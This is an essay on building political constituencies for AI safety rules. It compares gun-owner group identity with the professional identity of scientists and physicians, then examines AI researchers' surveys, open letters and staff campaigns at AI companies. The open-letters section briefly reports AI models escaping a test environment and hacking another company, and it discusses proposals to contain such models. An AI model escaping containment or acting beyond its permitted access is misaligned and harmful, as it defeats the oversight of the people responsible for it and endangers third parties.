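The letters may resemble the editorials because gun owners read the editorials, but both could also reflect other influences. The NRA's leaders and members heard the same conservative politicians and faced the same bills, and professional writers may have put the shared ideas into words first. One reader of Yamane's post suggested that attacks on gun ownership, rather than the NRA, had made gun owners into a group. Lacombe himself says the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service. There was no comparable set of gun owners whom the NRA never reached, so we can't tell from the texts alone how much the NRA shaped gun owners' identity.

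The letters are also a narrow sample, since they come from people who cared enough to write and whom an editor chose to print. They show what committed gun owners said and very little about the rest. The coding rules also slightly disadvantage supporters of gun control. A letter in favour of gun control counted as praising its own group only if it praised *gun control advocates*. A letter from a woman who wrote proudly as a mother would not have counted on that question, though it might have on the one about her life and values. Part of the gap therefore exists because supporters of gun control had other identities and no name for themselves.

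*Gun Ownership as a Social Identity* (Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild, 2019) uses surveys to separate owning a gun from thinking of oneself as a gun owner. It draws on an original survey conducted on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and a Pew Research Center survey of gun owners. The identity was stronger in people who had contact with the NRA or took part in social activities involving guns. Regardless of whether people owned a gun, the identity predicted their opposition to gun laws, how important they considered the issue and their readiness to act on it.

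Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since people who already identify strongly as gun owners are more likely to seek out the NRA. I would guess that influence runs both ways, but the survey can't show how strong it is in each direction.

### The steps from a hobby to a phone call

Taken together, this research suggests a sequence of five steps:

1. *Shared activity and services.* Union veterans founded the NRA in 1871 to improve civilians' marksmanship, and in 2017 its firearms programmes still drew more than a million participants a year. Huber, in *The NRA I Knew May Be Coming Back*, recalls joining in the late 1950s and sewing each marksmanship badge onto a jacket. Members also got magazines, places to shoot and company, which are selective incentives in Olson's sense.
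2. *A flattering description of the member.* Gun owners learn that they are honest, ordinary citizens who love their country.
3. *A named opponent.* The editorials set gun owners against politicians, the media and lawyers, and called supporters of regulation "fanatic" or "Communist".
4. *A threat.* A bill becomes an attack on the way these people live.
5. *A simple request.* Readers should contact their representatives, and the editorial tells them what to say.

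In a July 2002 editorial, Wayne LaPierre, who then ran the NRA, opposed a bipartisan Senate bill on sales at gun shows. According to CJR's *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?* (2018), he called the buyers "peaceable Americans" and the bill's supporters "our enemies", warned that the law would "ultimately touch every one of us", and asked readers to write, call or email their members of Congress.

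The first step is the easiest to overlook because it looks the least political. Huber joined to learn to shoot, and the political message reached people like Huber through an organisation they already liked. In an interview with Duke's Sanford School, Goss contrasts gun owners with smokers. Tobacco companies had plenty of money, but smokers had no equivalent of gun shows, ranges and hunting trips to turn people who used the same product into a group, and they never went to Congress in large numbers to fight cigarette taxes.

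The request matters because people are more likely to act when they believe acting will help. *Social Identity, Perceived Emotional Synchrony, Creativity, Social Representations* summarises three meta-analyses, which found that this belief, identity and a sense of injustice all predict collective action. Lacombe reports that letters and calls from NRA members far outnumbered those for gun control in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013. Members also contact officials more often than other gun owners do, though the people who join were probably more political already.

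### Gun control: a majority without a group

Goss describes a "gun control participation paradox" in which most people want strict gun laws but do not mobilise to get them. She estimates that American gun control groups had at most 268,000 members in the early 2000s, compared with about 4 million in the NRA and 3.2 million in Mothers Against Drunk Driving a decade earlier.

Goss's evidence suggests that the majority who supported gun control did care about the issue but were less likely to act on it. In one national survey, 20% of people who supported gun permits called gun control one of the most important issues to them, compared with 12% of opponents. If 75 people in every 100 supported permits and the rest opposed them, that would be 15 committed supporters and 3 committed opponents. In a 1987 poll, almost equal shares of the public said they cared enough to take a personal role in a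 movement for gun control (9%) or against it (10%). Yet in 1996 supporters of gun rights were about twice as likely as supporters of gun control to have acted, for example by joining a group or writing to Congress.

Goss blames the weakness of the gun control movement on organisation, money and strategy. Foundations were wary of paying for advocacy, and the women's associations that had once campaigned for such causes were in decline or had turned to other matters. Leaders presented gun control as a way to fight crime, which made it a subject for the police and policy experts rather than for parents. They also began by seeking national handgun bans instead of building up from modest local laws. In the letters Lacombe studied, supporters also showed no sense of themselves as a group. The two accounts are compatible, since an identity needs an organisation to spread it, but Goss's account is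 a reason not to treat identity as the whole explanation.

The more successful gun control campaigns drew on an identity that people already had. On Mother's Day 2000, women came to Washington for the Million Mom March. Goss reports in *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control* that marchers who took part out of concern for children's safety were more likely than others to be active months later. A mothers' group formed after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School also gained funding when it later merged with an organisation backed by Michael Bloomberg. Lacombe told CJR that he doubted advocates could create a distinct gun control identity, but thought they could appeal to identities people already care about.

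### What the identity costs

The NRA's success tied it to the Republican Party. Lacombe's chapter *Weaponized Group Identities and the Health of Democracy* (2021) describes it as a central pillar of the party. In the 2017 Pew data in his appendix, NRA members approved of Donald Trump more than other gun owners of the same party and ideology did. Such a group has a powerful ally, but Democrats can expect few of its votes whatever they do, and Republicans may come to assume that it has no alternative to them.

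There are some signs of that. IBTimes UK's *Done With Trump* reports that in April 2026 Trump missed the NRA's convention for the second year running. It also quotes a gun control group's figures that the NRA spent $54 million on Trump's 2016 campaign and $10 million in 2024. Membership has also fallen by roughly a million since 2018, according to news reports that Huber cites, so the association's weakness has causes besides its party ties. After the November 2026 elections, *The NRA's Post-Election Warning Raises a Much Bigger Question* (Edwards, 2026), published on a pro-gun website, covered the NRA's warning of new threats to gun rights alongside a call for bipartisan work.

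Moderates may also abandon an identity once it becomes associated with one political side. Gun Culture 2.0 (2020) points to a parallel in religion. The share of Americans who state no religious preference doubled in the 1990s, and the sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer argue that moderates and liberals were distancing themselves from the Christian Right.

The other drawback is hostility to compromise. If members see every rule as an attack on who they are, a leader who accepts one looks like a traitor. The New Republic describes a struggle inside the NRA after the Sandy Hook shooting between advocates of a scorched-earth approach and the lobbying arm that had long struck deals with Congress. Goss says the NRA has still approved some state laws keeping guns from domestic abusers, but very quietly.

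Both drawbacks would be greater for supporters of AI safety rules. The NRA mostly wants to stop bills, and American government gives a determined minority many chances to do that, often with the help of only one party. Supporters of AI safety rules have to pass bills, which usually takes votes from both parties except in states that one party controls. They also have to accept amendments, as they did in California and New York.

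### Four possible AI constituencies

The table applies the five steps to groups that might support AI safety rules. The entries are judgements, and a survey like the one by Lacombe and colleagues would be a better guide.

| Group | Shared activity | Flattering description | Named opponent | Threat | Simple request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Yes, through schools and parents' groups | Yes, as protectors | Yes, chatbot companies | Strong for children's use of AI | Yes, for child safety laws |
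| Creative workers | Yes, through unions and guilds | Yes, as makers of original work | Yes, companies that copy or replace them | Strong for income and control of their work | Yes, in contracts and copyright |
| Religious congregations | Yes, every week | Yes | Not clearly | Broad, to human dignity | Not yet |
| People opposed to AI | Mostly in local campaigns | Weak | Yes, AI companies | Yes, but it varies | Yes, against a local data centre |

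Parents are the closest parallel to gun owners. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified before a US Senate subcommittee. They had a specific harm and specific companies to blame. Goss observes that successful campaigns to regulate private behaviour, including the one against smoking, all eventually emphasised the effects on children. But the laws that most directly address these parents' concerns govern what chatbots may say to minors. Parents who win such a law have no obvious reason to campaign next for the reporting of catastrophic risks, unless an organisation they trust explains how the two issues are connected.

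Creative workers have the strongest organisations. In July 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months, video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract with protections against AI copies of their voices and movements. Their identity is partly based on their profession and its standards. As with parents, their demands have little to do with testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, so their support for safety rules would probably depend on an alliance.

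Congregations meet regularly, look after their members and have supported political movements before. Goss notes that the civil rights movement worked through Black churches. Pope Leo XIV has spoken about AI since his first days in office in May 2025, but parishioners who share his concern for human dignity, justice and labour still need to be told whom to call and about which bill. Hout and Fischer's argument also gives clergy reason for caution, because a congregation that becomes a lobby for one party's AI policy may lose members who favour the other.

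People who call themselves opposed to AI are angry and have an opponent, but avoiding a technology gives them little to do together. They resemble the letter writers who could describe the NRA as a villain but had no group identity of their own. Fights over data centres may change this by bringing neighbours to the same meetings, though most of them are probably there over water, power and bills rather than AI itself. An identity built on rejecting AI altogether would also have the NRA's second drawback, since a law that lets companies build powerful models once they have tested them looks like surrender to someone who wants no such models.

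The threat is the hardest step for AI safety rules in all four groups. A catastrophe would endanger everybody, so it doesn't single out any group as under attack. Gun owners were also defending something they already had, whereas supporters of AI safety rules are asking for something new. That changes a little once a law passes. Californians and New Yorkers now have AI safety laws that Congress could preempt, and organisers can ask them to defend those laws.

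## How professional identity differs from group identity

AI researchers are too few for their votes to threaten many legislators' re-election. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found about 165,000 people worldwide who had published AI papers between 2020 and early 2024, while the NRA had about 4 million members in the early 2000s. If researchers influence AI policy, they do so mainly through a professional identity, which is a person's sense of self as a practitioner of an occupation with its own expertise, standards and duties.

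The table compares this with the group identity of the previous section, using gun owners and physicians as examples.

| | Group identity (gun owners) | Professional identity (physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| How one enters | By taking up the activity and feeling part of the group | By training, examination and usually a licence |
| Where authority comes from | Numbers, votes and readiness to act | Knowledge that outsiders lack, and a reputation for using it honestly |
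| What counts as a threat | A law or insult aimed at members and their way of life | Interference with professional judgement, or an order to break the profession's duties |
| Who may speak | Any member from experience, and leaders whom members follow | People with recognised standing in the subject |
| What a dissenter risks | The group's friendship, and the label of traitor | Reputation, grants and promotion |

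Real groups mix professional and group identity. The American Medical Association (AMA) speaks for medical science, but it has also fought for doctors' incomes like a trade union. The risks of dissent can also vary within one occupation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while staff of the leading AI companies said their leaders encouraged such conversations.

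### Why impartiality matters more to experts

A legislator who gets a letter from an angry gun owner learns how the writer may vote, and doesn't have to believe the letter's argument. An expert's warning works only if the legislator believes it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is serious. Suppose also that an impartial expert would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where a danger is serious and in 10% of cases where it isn't. After a warning, the legislator should put the chance at

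(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

If the legislator thinks the expert is a campaigner who would also raise the alarm in half of the harmless cases, the same warning raises the estimated chance of harm only to 31%. If the legislator thinks the expert would give the warning whatever the facts, the estimate stays at 20%. Experts who campaign openly can therefore lose the trust that made their warnings persuasive.

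Experiments suggest that whether experts lose credibility by campaigning depends on what they campaign for. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by an invented climate scientist. The scientist's credibility held up after a general call for action on climate change but fell after a recommendation to build more nuclear power plants. The damage was clearer when the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Floyd Zhang reported in 2023 that seeing the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal and their interest in its information on Covid-19, and gained the journal very little among Biden's supporters. People seem much more tolerant of experts who call for action on a problem in their field than of experts who take a party's side.

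### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how experts can shape policy without votes or money. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who are recognised as experts on an issue and whose knowledge bears on policy. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), members share principles, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They can come from several professions, and a profession whose members disagree about policy is not an epistemic community. The standard example is the network of scientists and strategists behind the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

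Such a network has most influence when officials face a technical problem they don't understand. AI fits that description. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that 52% of surveyed officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

Experts have less influence when they disagree. In the example above, a warning from one impartial expert and reassurance from another equally reliable one cancel out, and the legislator is back at 20%. In principle, a field split 95 to 5 should be more persuasive than one split evenly, but a committee hearing with one witness from each side looks the same in both cases. Disagreement also lets politicians choose the expert whose advice they already like.

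Critics of Haas's theory argue that this happens even without open disagreement. Experts put forward many proposals, governments adopt the ones they can tolerate, and historians then credit the experts behind those proposals. A fair test of the theory must also count the proposals that governments didn't adopt.

### The atomic scientists, 1945–46

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress took up the May–Johnson bill on atomic energy, which the War Department had drafted. The bill allowed military officers to hold the top posts in a new atomic agency and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Its sponsors hoped to pass it quickly, and the House committee at first held one day of hearings.

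Scientists at the wartime laboratories in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had already begun forming local associations. That autumn the associations joined into a federation, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, which had roughly 3,000 members in 1946. The scientists wanted civilians to control atomic energy at home and an international body to control it abroad. They appealed to the freedom to do research and discuss it openly, and to a duty to tell the public what only they knew. Many had never met a politician. They gave talks to civic clubs, explained nuclear physics to senators and helped with a rival bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December.

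The profession was divided at first. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of its most famous members, urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which angered many younger colleagues. The scientists also had a personal stake, since they would have had to work under the security rules they opposed. But they widely agreed on civilian control. In March 1946 a Senate committee voted to let a military board review the new agency's work. Churches, unions and women's organisations, which had more voters than the scientists did, joined them in a letter-writing campaign, and the senators narrowed the board's role to military matters.

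President Truman signed the McMahon bill on August 1, 1946, and five civilian commissioners took charge of atomic energy the following January. The scientists had less success on openness. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress added strict secrecy rules, with the death penalty for the most serious offences. Plans for international control failed at the United Nations. The campaign succeeded on civilian control, where the scientists had a simple demand, a bill already before Congress and a broad alliance.

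### The physicians against nuclear war

A group of doctors in Boston, including the cardiologist Bernard Lown, founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961. The next year they published a set of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what a nuclear attack would do to their city. They estimated there might be up to 1,700 injured people for every doctor still able to work. A doctor who gave each patient ten minutes and worked twenty hours a day would need about 14 days to see everyone once.

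That calculation relied on the doctors' medical expertise. They knew how many burns beds a city had, though they had no special knowledge of missiles or Soviet intentions. They concluded that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear war, and appealed to doctors' shared duty to prevent what they cannot cure. They asked governments to stop testing nuclear weapons, and later to freeze and reduce their arsenals. In the early 1980s many also refused to join a Pentagon plan to reserve civilian hospital beds for casualties of a large war, because they thought it made nuclear war seem survivable.

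In 1980 Lown and Evgeni Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who treated the country's leaders, started International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They tried to limit it to medical subjects so that doctors from both blocs could join. The organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, which drew attention to a public letter Chazov had signed in 1973 denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Keeping silent about Soviet human rights had made the organisation possible, but critics took the silence as evidence that the doctors weren't impartial.

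The doctors' achievements are harder to identify than the physicists'. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and the superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, but many other people and pressures contributed to both treaties. The doctors' clearest achievement was making it difficult for officials to claim that a prepared country could look after its wounded.

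### Is AI research a profession?

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, whereas doctors need one to practise and can lose it. American engineers once had a licensing exam in software, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the body that ran it dropped it in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, has a code of ethics that obliges members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. The harshest penalty for breaking the code is expulsion, and expelled members can keep working. AI also has a scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but most researchers' careers depend much more on publishing at conferences. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, take on a public role.

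The lack of a licence is a smaller handicap than it seems. The atomic scientists had none, and both they and the anti-nuclear doctors built new organisations instead of waiting for established ones to act. Researchers can also enforce norms informally. Belfield describes how, in 2018, 50 of them threatened to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

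AI researchers lack the kind of shared code that gives the public a reason to think a doctor's first duty is to someone other than an employer. It would also be hard to agree on who counts as an AI researcher. An engineer at OpenAI, a professor of statistics and a sociologist who studies algorithms may all speak as AI experts, though their knowledge and interests are very different.

### What AI researchers think about regulation

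Three large surveys from 2024 allow a comparison between AI researchers and the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 American authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences for the Pew Research Center. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) questioned 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults about AI systems capable of experiences such as pleasure or pain. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4,260 usable responses from researchers in 92 countries and compared some of the responses with British surveys of the public.

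| Question | AI researchers or experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | About 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 68% agree | 85% agree | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Governments should regulate now (systems with subjective experience) | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree | Dreksler and colleagues |
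| Governments should ban such systems | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree | Dreksler and colleagues |
| The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% (UK) | O’Donovan and colleagues |

About four in five researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey took a side on immediate regulation, but they split almost equally, so the average response was neutral. An organiser trying to persuade them would therefore mostly meet people who have already made up their minds, not people who are indifferent. Each respondent saw a random seven of the 14 governance statements, so only about 290 researchers answered this one, and the margin of error on each figure is nearly six points. That could hide a modest majority either way, but it can't explain the gap between the researchers and the public's 66%.

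The statement was also about a kind of system that most respondents thought did not yet exist. Someone could reasonably want testing rules for today's models but see no hurry to regulate conscious ones, so the even split is weak evidence of respondents' views on laws like California's. McClain and colleagues asked about AI in general, and the experts were nearly as worried about weak regulation as the public was, even though 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. But both groups said only which error they feared more, so their answers don't show whether they would support a particular law.

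Researchers' views also vary with where they work. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Researchers in firms were also more likely to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

The surveys seem to contradict one another on catastrophic risk. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Since at least half of the answers were 5% or lower, the rest must have averaged at least 27%. Yet when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them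 most about AI, only about 3% of answers mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

Election polls show a similar difference between asking people to rate issues and asking them to choose one. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Some related answers also went into separate categories. Adding loss of control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment to existential risk brings the total to at most 12%. That is still a minority, and O'Donovan and colleagues have a good case that public debate gives a misleading picture of what the field worries about.

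Both surveys are open to criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said he regretted taking part in Grace's survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it might happen. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, and only about 5% of those invited completed it. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI's effects on society.

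All these answers also predate the events of 2026. Field and colleagues' interviews are more recent, from August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. However, some were invited because they had written about this subject, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. The public has meanwhile continued to favour more rules. In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little.

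### Open letters as professional mobilisation

AI researchers have mostly campaigned through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published one calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

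*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits such warnings with rapid political action, including the first global AI summit in Britain later that year and a network of government AI safety institutes. The timing fits, although ChatGPT was also alarming governments in the same months, independently of the letters. The governments' response also fits the criticism of Haas's theory. They set up institutes that advise and test, which cost companies little, and no government imposed a pause.

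Other AI experts fiercely criticized the letters, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects their objections. Some accused the signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others of ignoring the harm AI was already doing. The doctors who warned about nuclear war did not control the weapons, but critics pointed out that some of the people warning about AI ran the companies building it and could have paused on their own.

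A legislator could also fairly wonder whether *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, represented the views of a profession or of an industry. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. These employees know more than almost anybody about how fast the technology is moving. But Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic publicly supported the statement.

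The request was also mild. It asked only for the means to slow later models, not for a slowdown of today's, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. That probably helped it attract signatures across rival companies, but it gave legislators much less to vote on than the atomic scientists did.

In October 2026, 463 scientists from 34 countries published a letter that more closely resembles the physicians' campaign. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the letter calls for organisations to keep models capable of cyberattacks physically or logically separate from outside networks by default. It also calls for an international body to set standards for containing such models, and for developers to be required to report containment failures to that body. These demands are close to what the signatories know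 best. The reporting demand also resembles a duty that California already imposes and that New York will impose from January 2027.

Hinton and Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, did not. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports LeCun's view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. He and the signatories disagree about where AI is heading, but much less about what to do next, because containment standards are a normal response to engineering failures. The atomic scientists similarly got past their own divisions by campaigning for civilian control and leaving other arguments for later.

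Bengio's public roles show how hard it is to keep advice and advocacy apart. He signs campaign letters and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report states that it endorses no particular policy. This protects its standing with governments that disagree about regulation, though sceptical readers may still connect it with Bengio's advocacy.

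Letters with broader demands risk exposing how divided researchers are. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on whether such limits would work. Some thought that a limit precise enough to enforce would no longer match the danger it stood for. Others feared that governments would set limits too early and block useful work, or too late to matter. But almost all the interviewees favoured greater transparency, such as reports on how far companies have automated their own research. On this evidence, researchers are most likely to unite behind AI safety rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

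## Staff of AI companies: what gives them influence and what limits it

AI companies depend on their employees' work, which gives those employees a kind of influence that professors lack. Few people know how to train the most capable models, and rival companies are eager to hire those who do. Staff also know what happens inside the companies, which makes their warnings useful to legislators. Many own shares in their company and stand to lose money by criticising it, so legislators have less reason to suspect a false alarm.

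### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and few remain to complain. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps these people there longer and gives their complaints time to work.

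Employees' complaints have more influence when managers think the employees might leave. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 researchers sign a letter, managers think a fifth of them would resign if ignored, and each resignation would cost the company $5 million in delays and recruitment. Ignoring the letter then has an expected cost of 200 × 0.2 × $5 million, or $200 million, and the managers should give way if that would cost less. If a rival publicly offered jobs to all the signers, it might double the chance that they resign, and therefore the expected cost, even if it hired nobody.

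In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* show that Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, at first told Altman the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Altman later suggested a petition in which staff would say they would quit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Altman returned within days, which Fortune (2023) attributes to the threat of a brain drain.

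OpenAI's staff used their power to put Altman back in charge, which is an awkward precedent for advocates of AI safety rules. Murati summed up the directors' position as not wanting his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### The OpenAI campaign over a super PAC

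In 2026, OpenAI's staff complained about their president Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had announced that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

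OpenAI staff complained in February about the company's ties to the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the relationship. Lehane had advised on the super PAC's creation. Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

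On June 1 OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it and that it did not direct the super PAC Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview. Some were pleased, and Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff. But in May the head of a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders of his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

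Brockman told staff on Slack on June 11 that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. That left $25 million of his pledge unpaid. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, and staff gave it over $215,000. The public did not learn of Brockman's decision until the New York Times reported it on September 30.

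Accounts differ on how much the staff influenced that decision. The headline of Lovely's article credits them with forcing it. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it takes money from these employees and so has reason to flatter them. Brockman's message supports the staff's case, since it mentions the distraction to people at the company. However, the second payment, due in the first quarter, was already more than two months late, and Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He also left open the possibility of donating later, writing only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

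If the employees' pressure raised the chance of Brockman's decision by even ten percentage points, it kept an expected $2.5 million from the super PAC Leading the Future, over eleven times what they gave its rival. Brockman's decision did not cripple the group, which had received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and was still spending on at least 48 congressional races in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

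The most important change for AI safety rules may have been in Illinois. Within weeks of the employees' objections, OpenAI dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that requires audits. Build American AI, the super PAC's affiliated nonprofit, also endorsed SB 315, but only after it passed. Again, the staff were not the only possible cause, because Lehane was by then promoting state laws as a model for a federal one, and SB 315 suited that plan.

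### Where staff have won

The table compares this campaign with five others.

| Staff | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to analyse drone footage | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman's return | The board gave way within days |
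| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | A "right to warn" the public about AI risks | Legislators proposed whistleblower protections, and California passed some |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A union, partly to oppose military uses of AI | Google did not restore its weapons pledge |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Distance from Leading the Future | A public statement and no second donation |
| Several companies, 2026 | Government support for tools to slow automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea |

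About 4,000 Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google agreed to their demands, but the Pentagon took the work to other contractors, and Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. A union might have defended that promise better, because it would have remained after the letter campaign ended. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. DeepMind had some 2,000 employees in Britain, so the organisers were far from a majority.

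Staff have mostly won concessions that a company could make alone and with only moderate sacrifice. Slowing AI development is different because a company that slows down by itself may lose to its rivals, and an employee's threat to leave for another company doesn't remove that risk. This explains why *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees on automated AI research, addressed the American government instead of their employers. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

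The statement asked for little and left out the full extent of the dangers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi admires that omission because it let people with different views of the risks sign. But it also means a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would do if nothing happened. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who eventually signed were 8–10% of staff at the leading companies. By that guess, at least nine in ten did not sign, although some of them may never have seen the statement. In 2023, when Altman's job and their own shares were at risk, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling for his return.

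### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns in public can combine leaving with speaking out, which Hirschman called exit and voice and treated as alternatives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a thread that drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Coxon had worked at OpenAI until July, so he knew that company much better than Anthropic. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

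Legislators as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes the reaction as broader than those to earlier warnings by AI company staff. The reaction put pressure on Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, who were already writing an AI bill. In October, Coxon and two other former employees testified to New York City Council, where officials also questioned representatives of four AI companies under oath (dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026)). This is a great deal of attention for one resignation, but it has not produced a new law.

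Coxon could resign from Anthropic only once, and by resigning he gave up any say inside the company. But staff who stay can lose influence too. Hirschman described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, hoping to moderate war policy. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. Safety researchers who stay at an AI company for years could end up in the same position. Hubinger's statement had some effect because it was public and he still worked at Anthropic.

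### What holds staff back

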